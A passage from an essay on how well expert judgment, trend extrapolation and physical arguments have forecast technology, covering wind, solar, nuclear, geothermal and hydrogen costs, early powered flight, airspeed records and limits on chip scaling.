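The questions experts were asked may partly explain why their forecasts were too cautious. Gambhir, Green and colleagues (2021), in *How Are Future Energy Technology Costs Estimated*, point out that most elicitations asked how costs would respond to research funding, although building and installing a technology also makes it cheaper. Another reason, Ajay Gambhir told Quartz, is that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80 percent fall in costs over ten years, even though the cost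 of solar power has already fallen that fast.

### Wind power after 2015

Two wind surveys show in more detail how experts go wrong. In 2015 a team led by Berkeley Lab, an American national laboratory, asked 163 wind specialists to forecast the levelized cost of wind power, which is the price per unit of electricity at which a project covers its lifetime costs. Hernandez-Negron, Baker and Goldstein report in *Experience curves and the relatedness of technologies* that the median forecasts had costs falling by 24 to 30 percent between 2014 and 2030, depending on the type of wind farm. The specialists also gave a low-cost estimate, and they thought there was only a 10 percent chance that the actual cost would be lower.

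By 2019 the cost of onshore wind had fallen by 28 to 36 percent and that of offshore wind by 28 to 49 percent. The decline the specialists had expected to take 16 years took five, and costs were below even their low-cost scenario.

Extrapolating the trend would have predicted onshore wind costs no better than the experts did. Over the long run, onshore wind power had become 10 to 20 percent cheaper with each doubling of cumulative capacity, and the experts' median forecast was in line with that rate. From 2014 to 2019 it became 35 to 46 percent cheaper with each doubling, which Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* (2021) puts at two to four times the historical trend. Engineering assessments, a form of mechanistic argument that estimates cost from the design of the machine, also failed to predict this faster decline. Berkeley Lab concluded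 that virtually all the forecasts from around 2015 were wrong. Because the three kinds of evidence agreed, a forecaster in 2015 would have had little reason to expect costs to fall so quickly.

For offshore wind, the experts did better than the trend. Some studies showed costs rising between 2000 and 2014, so a forecaster who extrapolated from them would probably have predicted further rises. The experts correctly predicted a fall, though they badly underestimated its size.

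The experts had also identified the right cause. In 2015 they rated larger turbines as the most important source of savings, and expected the typical offshore turbine in Europe to grow from 3.4 megawatts in 2014 to 11 in 2030. It had reached 7 megawatts by 2019, nearly half of the expected growth in less than a third of the time. Fye and colleagues found a similar pattern in their archive, where experts were better at predicting whether something would happen than when.

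Berkeley Lab suggests several other reasons for the error, which it admits are speculative. Governments increasingly made developers bid against one another for contracts, which put downward pressure on costs. Offshore builders industrialised their foundations and installation work. Interest rates and steel prices were also low, but the survey's instructions were to ignore them, so it would be unfair to blame the specialists for that part of the error, which was perhaps 5 percent of the cost of onshore wind.

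The more accurate specialists gave wider ranges and were more optimistic, and onshore they tended to know the whole system or market rather than one component. Accuracy did not differ measurably between specialists at manufacturers, developers and universities. It is hard to learn from the optimism, because optimists will always be more accurate when costs fall unexpectedly fast. The wider ranges are a more useful sign, since they would also have helped if costs had been unexpectedly high.

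The team repeated the survey in 2020 with 140 specialists, who expected costs to fall by 17 to 35 percent by 2035 and by 37 to 49 percent by 2050. These percentages were similar to those of 2015, but the specialists now applied them to a much lower starting cost, so the cost they forecast for 2050 was about half the earlier figure. After a surprise, a forecast from Farmer and Lafond's random walk likewise starts from the new level and continues at the old rate. For onshore wind, the new survey forecast implied a learning rate of about 13 percent, well within the long-run range.

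The specialists did not expect costs to keep falling as fast as they had from 2014 to 2019. For offshore wind this caution looks sensible, since construction costs in Europe had already stopped falling. Extrapolating from those five years would have overestimated the fall in costs, the opposite of the error made in 2015.

### Solar power and official projections

Solar panels have the steadiest record of falling costs among the major energy technologies, but estimates of their learning rate vary because studies cover different periods and regions. Gambhir and colleagues reproduce a review in which published estimates range from 10 to 47 percent, with a mean of 23 percent. After five doublings of production, a learning rate of 10 percent would leave 59 percent of the original cost, while a rate of 47 percent would leave 4 percent.

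Wright's law also needs a forecast of how much the industry will build, and official bodies have forecast this poorly for solar power. For years the main scenarios of the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, showed yearly installations levelling off soon after publication, but the industry kept installing more. It added 452 gigawatts in 2024, according to figures in Mueller, Steffen and Schmidt's *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026). Many people used the agency's scenarios as forecasts, although they were meant only to describe the effect of existing policies.

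Such an error makes the price forecast wrong too. Suppose a forecaster knows that the true learning rate is 20 percent, but cumulative production ends up four times as large as the official projection. After those two extra doublings, the product will cost 36 percent less than forecast, even though the forecaster used the right law and the right rate. *Clean technology cost projections*, a collection of cost data for people who build energy models, notes that many projections for solar power and batteries are still too pessimistic.

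### Nuclear power

Lowering every expert forecast of energy costs would be a mistake, because forecasts for nuclear power have been too low. Planners hoped that reactors would get cheaper as the industry gained experience, but construction costs in several leading countries rose instead. Gambhir and colleagues find that in the 2010s forecasters were still overestimating cost reductions for nuclear power while underestimating them for offshore wind.

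None of the three kinds of evidence predicted nuclear power's rising costs at the start. There was no cost history to extrapolate, and the experts shared the hope that costs would fall. Trend extrapolation could have revealed the problem first, because a negative learning rate fitted to the early plants implies that the next ones will cost more. But this was possible only after several expensive reactors had been built, and only if the forecaster was willing to accept that a technology's costs can rise with experience. Farmer and Lafond's back-test, for example, left nuclear power out because its costs hadn't fallen.

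The mechanistic explanation is persuasive but came late. Most of the research that Gambhir and colleagues cite for it dates from 2011 to 2020. The explanation starts with unit size. A hundred gigawatts is about a hundred large reactors or 250 million 400-watt solar panels, so panel makers get far more chances to change something and see whether it works, and a failed experiment costs them little. Studies have found higher learning rates for technologies with small units, and faster learning where the design is simple and where the maker doesn't have to adapt it to each customer or site.

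A modular technology, one that a factory can make in identical units, scores well on all of these. A reactor has thousands of parts that depend on one another, and builders often have to alter the design to suit the site and the regulator. This argument would have been an impressive forecast in 1965, but the people who worked it out already knew that solar power had become cheap and nuclear power had not.

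The mechanism does more than label the technologies that became cheaper, because it also explains some differences within nuclear power. Costs rose in the United States, where utilities customised their plants, while Mueller and colleagues report stable or falling costs in France and South Korea, where a steady group of suppliers built standard designs in series. The French example is open to dispute, since Mueller and colleagues also cite Arnulf Grubler's 2010 study of the French programme, subtitled "A case of negative learning by doing". South Korea is the safer example, and Atouife and Jenkins (2026), in *The structure of technological learning*, also treat it as evidence that nuclear builders can learn within one country.

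Meng and colleagues' forecasts for 2030 will allow a better test. Their trend models gave lower costs than the experts for the more modular technologies and higher costs for the less modular ones, so the experts expected the two groups to differ less than their cost histories suggest. In 2030, both sets of forecasts can be compared with actual costs to see whether the experts knew something about the big projects that wasn't in the cost data.

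### Asking experts about the design instead of the cost

If experts understand a technology well but are bad at turning that understanding into a price, a forecaster can change what they are asked to do. Engineers know the technology, but how many people buy it often depends on policy, financing and public opinion, so one proposed procedure passes the forecast back and forth between technical experts and people who study policy and how technologies spread. In a pilot study, forecasters who were briefed on these outside factors gave wider ranges than those who received no help. Energy experts' ranges have been too narrow, so this is a change in the right direction, but it doesn't yet show that the forecasts are more accurate.

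Sievert, Schmidt and Steffen went further in a 2024 paper on machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, and did not ask experts to estimate costs. As Mueller and colleagues describe the method, experts instead rate how complex each component's design is and how much customisation it needs. The forecaster then projects the cost from the spread of learning rates that existing technologies with similar ratings have had. The method combines experts' knowledge of the design, a mechanistic argument about which features matter, and numbers from the historical record.

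Sievert and her co-authors back-tested the method on onshore wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to collect heat. The projected cost ranges overlapped with the actual costs by 83 to 100 percent. This is promising for a method that needs no cost history of the technology, but three technologies is a very small sample, and wide ranges make overlap more likely. Hindsight may also affect the ratings, because somebody who rates the complexity of a solar panel today knows how cheap it became and may call it simple partly for that reason. A harder test would use ratings made before the costs were known and would include a failure such as nuclear power.

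Expert forecasts of geothermal power costs differ from the global historical trend. In 2024 the International Energy Agency used expert elicitation to project cost falls of up to 80 percent by 2035. Mueller and colleagues listed all 514 geothermal power plants commissioned since 1950 and found cost data for 206. They estimate that costs rose by 20 percent with each doubling of capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval from about 3 to 41 percent. Developers had used the hottest and shallowest sites first, and drilling crews can apply little of what they learn at one reservoir to the next. In the United States, where the geology is more uniform and the oil industry supplies trained crews, they estimate that costs fell by 18 percent per doubling, though with wide uncertainty.

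The experts' reply is that new designs will escape this history. Enhanced geothermal plants fracture the rock to make their own reservoir, and closed-loop plants circulate fluid through sealed wells, so neither has to find natural hot water. Mueller and colleagues asked eleven experts to rate them, and converted the answers to a scale from 1 to 3:

| Type of plant | Complexity | Need for customisation |
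|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Enhanced | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Closed-loop | 2.4 | 2.2 |

The new plants are more complex than the old ones and need about as much customisation, or slightly less. Mueller and colleagues conclude that costs are unlikely to fall rapidly worldwide, although individual regions may do well. Two of the three helped to devise the rating method, so they aren't neutral about its value. Elicitation produced both the 80 percent figure and the ratings that cast doubt on it.

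### What counts as experience

After choosing a learning rate, a forecaster must still decide what to count as previous production, and for a young technology this choice can matter more than the rate. Atouife and Jenkins examine this problem for electrolysers, machines that split water to make hydrogen. Alkaline machines, the older of the two main types, had reached about 22.6 gigawatts of installed capacity by 2024. Proton exchange membrane (PEM) machines, which use costly metals such as platinum and iridium, had reached only about 1.1 gigawatts.

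Suppose the learning rate is 20 percent and the core of a PEM machine costs $600 per kilowatt. Halving that cost requires capacity to double 3.1 times, reaching 8.6 times its starting level. If production of either type lowers the cost of both, the starting capacity is about 24 gigawatts, and the industry has to add roughly 180 more. If only PEM production lowers the cost of PEM machines, the industry has to add about 9 gigawatts. Atouife and Jenkins estimate the spending needed at about $60 billion in the first case and $3 billion in the second.

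Sharing knowledge appears to slow a technology down because, in the formula, cost falls with each doubling of cumulative production, and a small separate base doubles sooner than a large shared one. If makers add 100 gigawatts, split equally between the two types, the same arithmetic puts the PEM cost at about $350 with shared learning and about $175 with separate learning. Trade barriers could slow the fall in costs if Chinese and Western manufacturers each learn only from their own output, because the same total production would be spread over more curves.

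More than half the cost of a hydrogen plant lies outside this core, in supporting equipment and construction, and forecasts of that part depend on whether builders are assumed to learn from projects abroad. For the United States, Atouife and Jenkins find a difference of about $215 per kilowatt in 2030 between fully local and fully global learning. Together with the uncertainty about the core, the choice of structure can change the cost of American hydrogen by about $0.75 per kilogram, when hydrogen from natural gas costs around $1. These illustrations show that two people can both use Wright's law and disagree by a factor of two. They rely on assumed learning rates and invented market shares, so they can't establish which structure is right.

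Offshore wind had the same ambiguity in 2015. Hernandez-Negron and colleagues express it as a formula:

C = C₀ · [A · N^(−w) + (1 − A) · n^(−w)]

C₀ is the cost of offshore wind power at the start, n is the factor by which offshore capacity has grown since then, N is the factor by which all wind capacity has grown, and w is the strength of learning, as before. A is the share of the offshore cost that comes from mature onshore technology. Offshore wind counts as a new industry if A is 0 and as an offshoot of onshore wind if A is 1, in which case its cost falls slowly because the onshore industry is already so large. In 2017 less than 4 percent of the world's wind capacity was offshore. At a learning rate of 20 percent, doubling offshore capacity with no change onshore would therefore cut the offshore cost by 20 percent if A is 0 and by about 1 percent if A is 1.

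Hernandez-Negron and colleagues found that moving between these extremes changes the forecast as much as changing the learning rate by 40 to 60 percent. The 2015 survey forecasts look like those of people who saw offshore wind as an offshoot. That view would explain why specialists who knew the technology so well expected it to improve so slowly, though nobody asked them whether they held it.

The dispute over geothermal power also depends partly on which plants count toward the starting capacity. At a learning rate of 20 percent, an 80 percent fall in cost takes a little over seven doublings, or about 150 times the starting capacity. If the count includes seventy years of conventional plants, nobody will build that much by 2035. If it includes only a handful of pilot plants, that much growth is possible, and the forecast then depends on whether such complex projects can achieve a learning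 rate close to 20 percent.

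## Heavier-than-air flight and the curve of top speeds

The mechanistic explanation of nuclear costs came after the fact. Aviation is a fairer test of mechanistic argument, because people published such arguments for and against powered flight before anyone had achieved it. Aviation also has a long trend in top speed, which some forecasters extended much too far.

### The case against flying machines

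The American astronomer Simon Newcomb, in *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), compared two flying machines of the same design, one twice as large in every dimension. The larger one has eight times the volume, and so eight times the weight, but only four times the wing area. Its engine gives between four and eight times the power. Small machines therefore have the advantage, and Newcomb expected the first successful one to be "the handiwork of a watchmaker", able to lift nothing heavier than an insect.

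Newcomb took the argument further in an essay that Today in Science History dates to 22 October 1903, two weeks after a crewed flying machine built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, fell into the Potomac River. The Wright brothers flew eight weeks after the essay. In the version in Newcomb's *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, an inventor makes a machine that fits in a watch-case and can carry a button round the room. If the button weighs twice as much as the machine, the wings can hold up three times the machine's weight in all. At double the size, they can hold up 12 times the original machine's weight, but the larger machine takes up eight of that, leaving enough for two buttons. At triple the size, the wings can hold up 27 times the original weight, which is exactly what the machine now weighs, so it can't carry any buttons, and a larger machine would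 fall.

Newcomb concluded that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could carry people long distances through the air, and he thought this was as well demonstrated as any physical fact could be. In his view, an inventor would need something like a material a hundred times as strong as steel, along with an unknown source of power.

George Melville, the US Navy's engineer-in-chief, argued from the record of failure. In a 1901 passage that Futility Closet's *Unquote* (2012) reproduces, he wrote of commercial flight that "man is to-day no nearer fulfillment than he was ages ago". His expert judgment rested on extrapolating a flat trend. Newcomb argued similarly that people almost never solve a problem that defeated their predecessors unless they first discover some wholly new agency.

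But heavier-than-air flight was already making progress in the 1890s. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal made more than 2,000 glides between 1891 and 1896. In 1896, a steam-driven model of Langley's that weighed about 25 pounds flew more than half a mile. So Newcomb's forecast of a machine that could lift only an insect was out of date when he published it.

### What the scaling argument proves

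The lift of a wing is

L = k · C · S · V²

Here S is the wing area, V is the speed through the air, C is a lift coefficient that depends on the wing's shape and angle, and k is a constant for the pressure of moving air. Now let s be the size of the machine, so that its weight is w·s³ and its wing area is a·s². Lift equals weight when

s = (k · a / w) · C · V²

For a given design and speed, there is therefore a largest machine that can fly, as Newcomb believed. But this maximum size is proportional to the lift coefficient and to the square of the speed. If a machine two inches across can just stay up at 5 miles per hour, the limit at 30 miles per hour is 36 times as large, or 6 feet across. Lilienthal had found that, at small angles, curved wings gave three to seven times the lift of flat ones, and even a factor of three raises the limit to 18 feet. The Wrights' machine was 40 feet across.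 They made up the difference with light construction, using struts and wire to brace two cloth-covered wings into a stiff frame, whereas Newcomb had thought a flying machine would need a new kind of sheet metal.

In the 1903 essay, Newcomb accepted that a flat wing ten feet square could carry a man at a few hundred feet per second, but he objected that such a machine could never land, because it would fall as soon as it slowed down. *The Achievement of Flight*, a NASA history, opens with the telegram in which Orville Wright announced the first flights and reported an average speed through the air of 31 miles per hour, or about 45 feet per second. The first flight was into a strong wind, so the machine crossed the ground at less than 7 miles per hour. Lilienthal had already shown with his gliders that a person could land on wings.

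The inventor Alexander Graham Bell had noted that a builder could avoid the problem by changing the design as the machine grew. Newcomb also conceded this point, replying that his law applied only to machines on the same model. That is correct, but it means he had not proved that every possible design would fail.

The law itself has held up well. Larger aircraft do have less wing area for their weight, and they fly faster to compensate. A US government study that NASA took part in gives the maximum weight of the JN-4, an early biplane, as 2,145 pounds and that of a Boeing 747 as 775,000 pounds. Each square foot of wing carried about 1.5 pounds on the Wrights' machine, 6 on the JN-4 and 141 on the 747.

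The same law may have contributed to Langley's failure. His crewed machine was roughly a fourfold enlargement of his models, and its weak structure is a likely reason it failed. Newcomb also pointed out that scaling favours airships, whose lift grows with volume while their drag grows with surface area. He thought an airship at least 800 feet long might outrun the fastest Atlantic liner. In 1936 the *Hindenburg*, at 804 feet, cruised at about twice a liner's speed.

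### Measuring the parts

Believers in flight had no better theory than Newcomb, but they had measurements. In his 1894 survey, the railway engineer Octave Chanute reviewed the failed attempts one by one and asked in the *Conclusion* what they could contribute to a solution. He divided flight into ten smaller problems, including the motor, the wing area and safe landing, and considered balance in the air the most important of those remaining.

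The Wrights followed this approach. When their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated, they built a wind tunnel and tested scores of miniature wings in it. They concluded that k was about 0.0033 (with lift in pounds, area in square feet and speed in miles per hour), rather than the 0.005 engineers had used since the eighteenth century. Every calculation that used the old figure overstated lift by about half. The remaining shortfall came mostly from the shape of the wings. Their next glider had wings measuring 32 feet by 5 instead of 22 by 7, and it performed much as they had calculated.

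Gliders also show how much power an aeroplane needs. A glider that travels G feet forward for each foot it drops has a drag of 1/G of its weight, so the engine must supply

P = W · V / (G · η)

where W is the weight and η is the share of the engine's power that the propellers turn into thrust. The Wrights' 1903 machine weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot. With a speed of 45 feet per second, a G of 7 and an η of 0.75, the formula gives just under 12 horsepower. The engine they built for it gave about 12.

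The correction to k mattered because the old value implied that the same wings would hold the machine up at 25 miles per hour, which takes about 9.5 horsepower. The machine actually needed to reach 31 miles per hour, and an engine that size couldn't have pushed it that fast.

Newcomb asked how many times his button-carrying machine could be enlarged before it failed, and whether any size could carry a person, but he never made a calculation like this. He said only that one might well hesitate to answer yes. The Wrights' argument was better because they had measured the quantities he left unknown.

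Even so, it didn't give them a date. Wilbur Wright later recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The experts in Fye and colleagues' archive had the same trouble with dates. In October 1908, The Dominion's *The Limits of Flight* reported that Newcomb still doubted that aviation had made great practical progress. By 1911 an aviator had flown from St. Louis to New York, and Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted Newcomb's proof against him. People remember his forecast because it was so wrong, which means it doesn't show how often such arguments fail.

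### Trends available in 1900

A forecaster in 1900 had little to extrapolate. The length of Lilienthal's glides was a poor indicator of progress because it depended on the hill and the wind as well as the wings. His longest glide was about 1,200 feet, and the series ended in 1896, when he died in a crash.

Engine weight was a better quantity to extrapolate. The steam engine in Henri Giffard's airship of 1852 weighed somewhat over 100 pounds per horsepower with its boiler, and by the mid-1890s the lightest steam engines weighed less than 10. Weight per horsepower had therefore halved roughly every 12 years. But the trend doesn't show when flight becomes possible unless someone works out how light an engine has to be. The Wrights flew with an engine of about 15 pounds per horsepower, a level the trend had passed by about 1890.

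A forecaster who combined the trend with a good calculation of the power required would have predicted flight more than ten years too early. Langley's 1903 machine failed even though its 52-horsepower petrol engine weighed only about 4 pounds per horsepower, far less per horsepower than the Wrights' engine. Hiram Maxim, who had built a huge steam-driven machine in the 1890s, claimed in *Artificial and Natural Flight* that successful aeroplanes differed from his only in framework, because their builders no longer needed a boiler and water tank. His explanation leaves out control in the air, which the Wrights had spent years learning on gliders.

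### From airspeed records to orbit

Once aeroplanes existed, forecasters had an excellent speed trend to extrapolate. The official airspeed record rose from 127 miles per hour in 1913 to 755 in 1953 and 2,070 in 1965, an average of about 5.5 percent a year.

The rocket engineer G. Harry Stine wrote in *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* that in 1953 staff at the US Air Force's research office plotted the top speeds of all vehicles since prehistory. The speeds of horses, ships, trains and aeroplanes had each levelled off in turn, but each successor was faster, so the combined curve kept getting steeper. Air Force officers used the curve to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital speed late in 1957 and escape the Earth's gravity soon after. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik into orbit in October 1957 and a probe that escaped the Earth's gravity in January 1959.

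The predicted date depended heavily on what the officers counted, so its accuracy is weaker support for trend extrapolation than it appears. Extending the aeroplane records from 1913 to 1953 at a constant percentage rate gives orbital speed, about 17,500 miles per hour, in about 2024. Starting from 1909 instead gives about 2004. The curve reaches orbital speed in 1957 only if it includes missiles and assumes that growth will accelerate. The prediction also comes from an account Stine wrote in 1961, after the event. The officers had drawn the curve to persuade the Air Force to prepare for space flight.

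Experts were too cautious at first. An editor's introduction to Stine's article lists several forecasts from around that time, including two that *Look* magazine compiled from scientific opinion:

| Forecast | Person in space or orbit | Space station | Trip to the Moon |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. M. Levitt, planetarium director, soon after Sputnik | 1968 | 1980 | about 2000 |
| *Look*, early 1958 | 1970–1980 | none given | 1990s |
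| Stine, around 1958 | 1967 | 1970 | none given |
| *Look*, January 1960 | by end of 1961 | 1970 | 1967–1969 |
| What happened | 1961 | 1971 | 1969 |

Expert forecasts of the Moon landing went from decades too late in 1958 to almost exactly right in 1960. By then both superpowers had crewed programmes under way, so the experts could judge actual projects instead of guessing how much governments would be willing to spend.

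Stine then went much further. He noticed that the speed curve bent upwards even on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth is a straight line. A curve of that sort behaves roughly like

v = C / (T − t)^p

where v is speed, t is the year, C and p are positive constants, and speed becomes infinite in year T. Stine put T at 1982 and predicted "near-infinite speeds" for crewed vehicles by then, adding that this might be too conservative. He had no idea what the means would be, but assumed that a breakthrough must be coming because the curve required one. By the same method, a single person would control as much energy as the sun produces by 1981, and people born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents.

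Relativity, published in 1905, had already ruled out the speed forecast, because nothing can travel faster than light. Apollo astronauts reached nearly 25,000 miles per hour in 1969, and no crew has gone much faster since. Damien Broderick asked Stine about the forecast decades later and reported in *PREDICTION: Naive extrapolation* (1996) that Stine stood by it.

### Why aircraft stopped getting faster

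A more cautious forecaster who extrapolated the 1913–1965 rate would also have been badly wrong, predicting an aeroplane speed record above 50,000 miles per hour by 2026. The record is 2,193 miles per hour, which an SR-71 spy plane set in 1976. Rocket planes have gone faster, but the fastest of them, the X-15, made its record flight in 1967. *Forecasting maximum speed of aeroplanes* (Murthy and Staib, 1984) compared eight models for this one quantity, so choosing a curve also required judgment.

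Part of the explanation is physical. At a given height, drag rises with about the square of speed and the power needed to overcome it with about the cube, so doubling the speed takes about eight times the power. Drag rises further near the speed of sound, where shock waves form. Propellers also lose efficiency as their tips approach that speed, and the piston-engine record of 1939 stood for thirty years. Jets and rockets avoided the propeller's limit, which broadly fits Stine's pattern of successors.

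Heat is harder to escape. Air that a fast aircraft brings to rest against its nose reaches a temperature of about

T₀ = T · (1 + 0.2 M²)

where T is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvin and M is the Mach number, the speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. At cruising heights, where the air is at about −56°C, this gives 117°C at Mach 2, roughly what Concorde's aluminium could stand. At Mach 3.3 it gives about 415°C, and the SR-71 needed a titanium airframe. At Mach 6 the figure is about 1,500°C, close to the melting point of steel.

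Faster aircraft are possible, as the X-15 proved, but these constraints make them expensive, and each increase in speed saves passengers less time. A 3,500-mile flight takes nearly 12 hours at 300 miles per hour and 6 hours at 580. Concorde, at about 1,350, cut that to 2.6 hours. Tripling the speed again would save only another 1.7 hours, and the trip to the airport would take as long as before. Concorde also burned far more fuel per passenger than a 747, and sonic booms kept it off most overland routes. Only 14 entered airline service, and the last retired in 2003.

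Military demand weakened too. Air forces had paid for most of the gains since the 1930s, but by the 1960s missiles could deliver warheads faster than any bomber, and satellites were taking over much of the work of spy planes. The successor implied by Stine's pattern arrived, but it carried no pilot, so it did not raise the speed record for crewed aircraft.

The slowdown was not obvious at the time. In the early 1970s, Aerospace magazine, an American industry publication, still described hydrogen-fuelled airliners flying at three times Concorde's speed as a future possibility, with rocket transports to follow much later. At a later conference on starship research, a speaker named Whitesides calculated that crewed vehicles would reach the speed of light by 2060 if tenfold gains in speed resumed. Kevin Kelly, who reports this on his blog The Technium, calls it a "big if" and suggests that steady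 doubling occurs in information technologies but not in energy technologies, including transport, solar power and batteries. The falling price of solar panels is a counterexample. Cheaper panels attract more buyers, whose purchases pay for further improvement, whereas by the 1970s few customers would pay for a faster aeroplane.

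## Predicted physical limits in computing

Computer chips are the best-known example of steady doubling in technology, and engineers were calculating the physical limits that would end it before Gordon Moore had described it. Chips passed most of the predicted limits, but the limit on clock speed held while the industry's own experts were still forecasting rapid growth.

### Moore's two forecasts

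Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, estimated how many components a chip should have to minimize the cost of each one. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, but a bigger circuit is more likely to contain a defect. The best number was about 50 in 1965 and had been doubling every year. Moore forecast that it would reach 65,000 by 1975.

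Moore had very little data. The Computer History Museum's *1965* describes a line through five points from 1959 to 1964, which he extended by 11 years. Under Farmer and Lafond's formula, when a forecast that long is based on five yearly changes, error in estimating the trend adds more than twice as much variance as future shocks do.

Moore took the date from the trend, but he also checked that the chip was possible. Manufacturers could already place transistors two thousandths of an inch apart, so 65,000 of them would fit in a quarter of a square inch. He knew of no physical barrier to making every chip work. People worried more about heat, but a flat chip has a cooling surface close to every component, and smaller circuits can run faster for the same power per unit of area.

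The yearly doubling roughly held. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) then split the 65,000-fold growth since 1959 into its causes. Chips had 20 times the area, and finer lines fit 32 times as many components in the same area, which together gave a factor of 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called cleverness, such as wasting less space between components. He saw no reason for the first two to slow down, but the newest memory designs had almost no wasted space left, so he estimated that cleverness could add at most another factor of four. He concluded that the doubling time would lengthen to two years by about 1980.

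His own numbers imply slightly faster growth. A 640-fold increase over 16 years is 9.3 doublings, or one every 1.7 years. He expected chips with several million components within ten years, and the one-megabit memory chips of the mid-1980s had about two million. Extending the original yearly doubling to 1985 would have given 67 million. The more accurate forecast extrapolated two of the causes of growth and applied a limit argument to the third.

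Mollick (2006) finds that Moore's law has not performed well enough to justify the praise it receives. Both the rate and the indicator changed over time. In 1965 Moore counted components on the chip with the lowest cost per component, but in 1975 he counted them on the most complex chips available.

### Limits that engineers got past

Four years before Moore's first paper, Wallmark and Marcus (1961), two engineers at the Radio Corporation of America, declared in *Maximum packing density and minimum size of semiconductor devices* that "the end of the road to smaller size has already been reached". In a longer paper, *Minimum Size and Maximum Packing Density of Nonredundant Semiconductor Devices* (1962), they put the smallest practical device at a cube about 10 microns (a hundredth of a millimetre) across. They assumed a computer with 100,000 components that had to run for a month between failures.

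The predicted limit on device size rested on four arguments. Components packed closely together overheat. Cosmic rays can upset or damage a small device. Manufacturing tools have limited precision. Transistors also depend on impurity atoms in the silicon, and the number of these atoms varies by chance. If a region should hold N of them, the typical variation is √N, which is a larger fraction of N when N is small. At a common concentration, a cube one micron across holds about 100,000 impurity atoms, with a typical variation of 0.3 percent, while a cube a tenth as wide holds about 100, with a variation of 10 percent.

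These effects are real, and *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) lists one of them, random variation in impurities, among the problems of modern transistors. But by 1975 manufacturers were drawing 5-micron lines, so the working parts of their devices were already below the supposed minimum. Wallmark and Marcus had restricted their claim to devices without redundancy and suggested redundancy as a way around the limit, though engineers didn't need it at this scale. Intel's 80286 processor of 1982 had more than 100,000 transistors and features of about 1.5 microns, and it ran reliably without redundant components. The estimate was too pessimistic, and one of its four causes, the precision of the tools, reflected the technology of 1961 rather than a law of physics.

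Hoeneisen and Mead, in *Fundamental limitations in microelectronics* (1972), reached a much smaller minimum by studying one kind of transistor in detail. In it, an electrode called the gate switches a current on and off in the silicon channel beneath, from which it is insulated by a thin film of oxide. The film breaks down if it is too thin for the voltage, and if the channel is too short, current punches through from one end to the other whatever the gate does. They calculated a minimum channel length of a few tenths of a micron, one tenth of the smallest then in use. They found that chance variation in impurities was a less severe limit.

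Chipmakers passed this minimum in the late 1990s by changing conditions that the calculation had assumed. Breakdown and punch-through both depend on voltage, and *The Incredible Shrinking Transistor* traces a fall in supply voltage from 5 volts in the early 1990s to 1.2 volts around 2005. Engineers also learned to put extra impurities exactly where they would stop punch-through. The 1972 paper was, if anything, encouraging at the time, because a transistor a tenth as long leaves room for about a hundred times as many.

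Trend extrapolation did well over the same years. *VLSI Device Trends and Limitations* (1988) extrapolated the historical shrinkage of 13 percent a year to features of 0.1 micron around 2000. Chips reached 0.13 micron in 2001 and 0.09 micron in about 2004.

The next limit came from optics. Chipmakers print circuits with light, and a lens can't focus light to a spot narrower than about

d = λ / (2 · NA)

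where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. With the industry's 193-nanometre lasers and an NA of 1.4, d is 69 nanometres (a nanometre is a thousandth of a micron). As Markov points out, manufacturers nevertheless used these lasers for the generations of chips called 45, 22 and even 14 nanometres. By then the names were only labels, but the tightest wiring on Intel's 14-nanometre chips really was about 26 nanometres wide.

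The formula is correct for the blur in a single exposure. But engineers distorted the stencil so that the blurred image came out in the shape they wanted, and they printed dense patterns in several passes, each filling gaps left by the last. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) reports that in 2001 the industry expected optical printing to last until the 65-nanometre generation of 2007. The successor to optical printing, extreme ultraviolet light, entered mass production only in 2019.

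Leakage through the gate's insulating film was a more immediate problem. Electrons can tunnel through a very thin barrier, and the current grows exponentially as the barrier gets thinner. In *MOS Scaling* (1998), the Intel engineers Thompson, Packan and Bohr calculated that silicon dioxide would leak too much below about 1.6 nanometres, a few atoms thick. For the gate to control the channel, the channel had to be about 45 times as long as the film was thick, so they put the shortest workable gate at 0.10 micron and expected production to reach it in 2002.

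Gates were already down to about 0.065 micron in 2001. Thompson and colleagues had assumed that designers would accept a leakage of about 1 nanoampere per micron of transistor width when the transistor was off, but the industry's 2001 plan allowed 10 nanoamperes that year and 300 by 2005. Manufacturers later changed the insulating material as well. A gate controls the channel through its capacitance, which is proportional to κ/t, where κ is the insulator's dielectric constant and t is its thickness. An insulator with five times the κ can be five times as thick and give the same capacitance, and far fewer electrons tunnel through it. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) dates the switch to hafnium-based insulators to 2007.

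Thompson and colleagues made a good conditional forecast when they said that progress would need a new insulator. However, their list of four leading candidates didn't include hafnium oxide.

### The limit on clock speed

A processor works in steps, and its clock speed is the number of steps per second. For thirty years smaller transistors also meant faster clocks, for a reason that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out in 1974. The power a transistor uses in switching is roughly

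P = C · V² · f

where C is its capacitance, V the supply voltage and f the clock speed. Shrink every dimension and the voltage by a factor k, and C and V both fall by k while the transistor can switch k times as fast. Its power therefore falls by k². Since k² times as many transistors now fit in the same area, the chip gives off no more heat than before. Bohr (2007), in *A 30 Year Retrospective on Dennard's MOSFET Scaling Paper*, describes how these rules became a guide for the whole industry.

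If the voltage stays the same as transistors shrink, each transistor uses as much power as before, and heat per unit of area doubles when k is 1.4, the usual step between generations. It almost triples if designers use all the extra speed that the higher voltage allows, because power density then rises as k³, as the National Academies' *Computers of the Future* explains.

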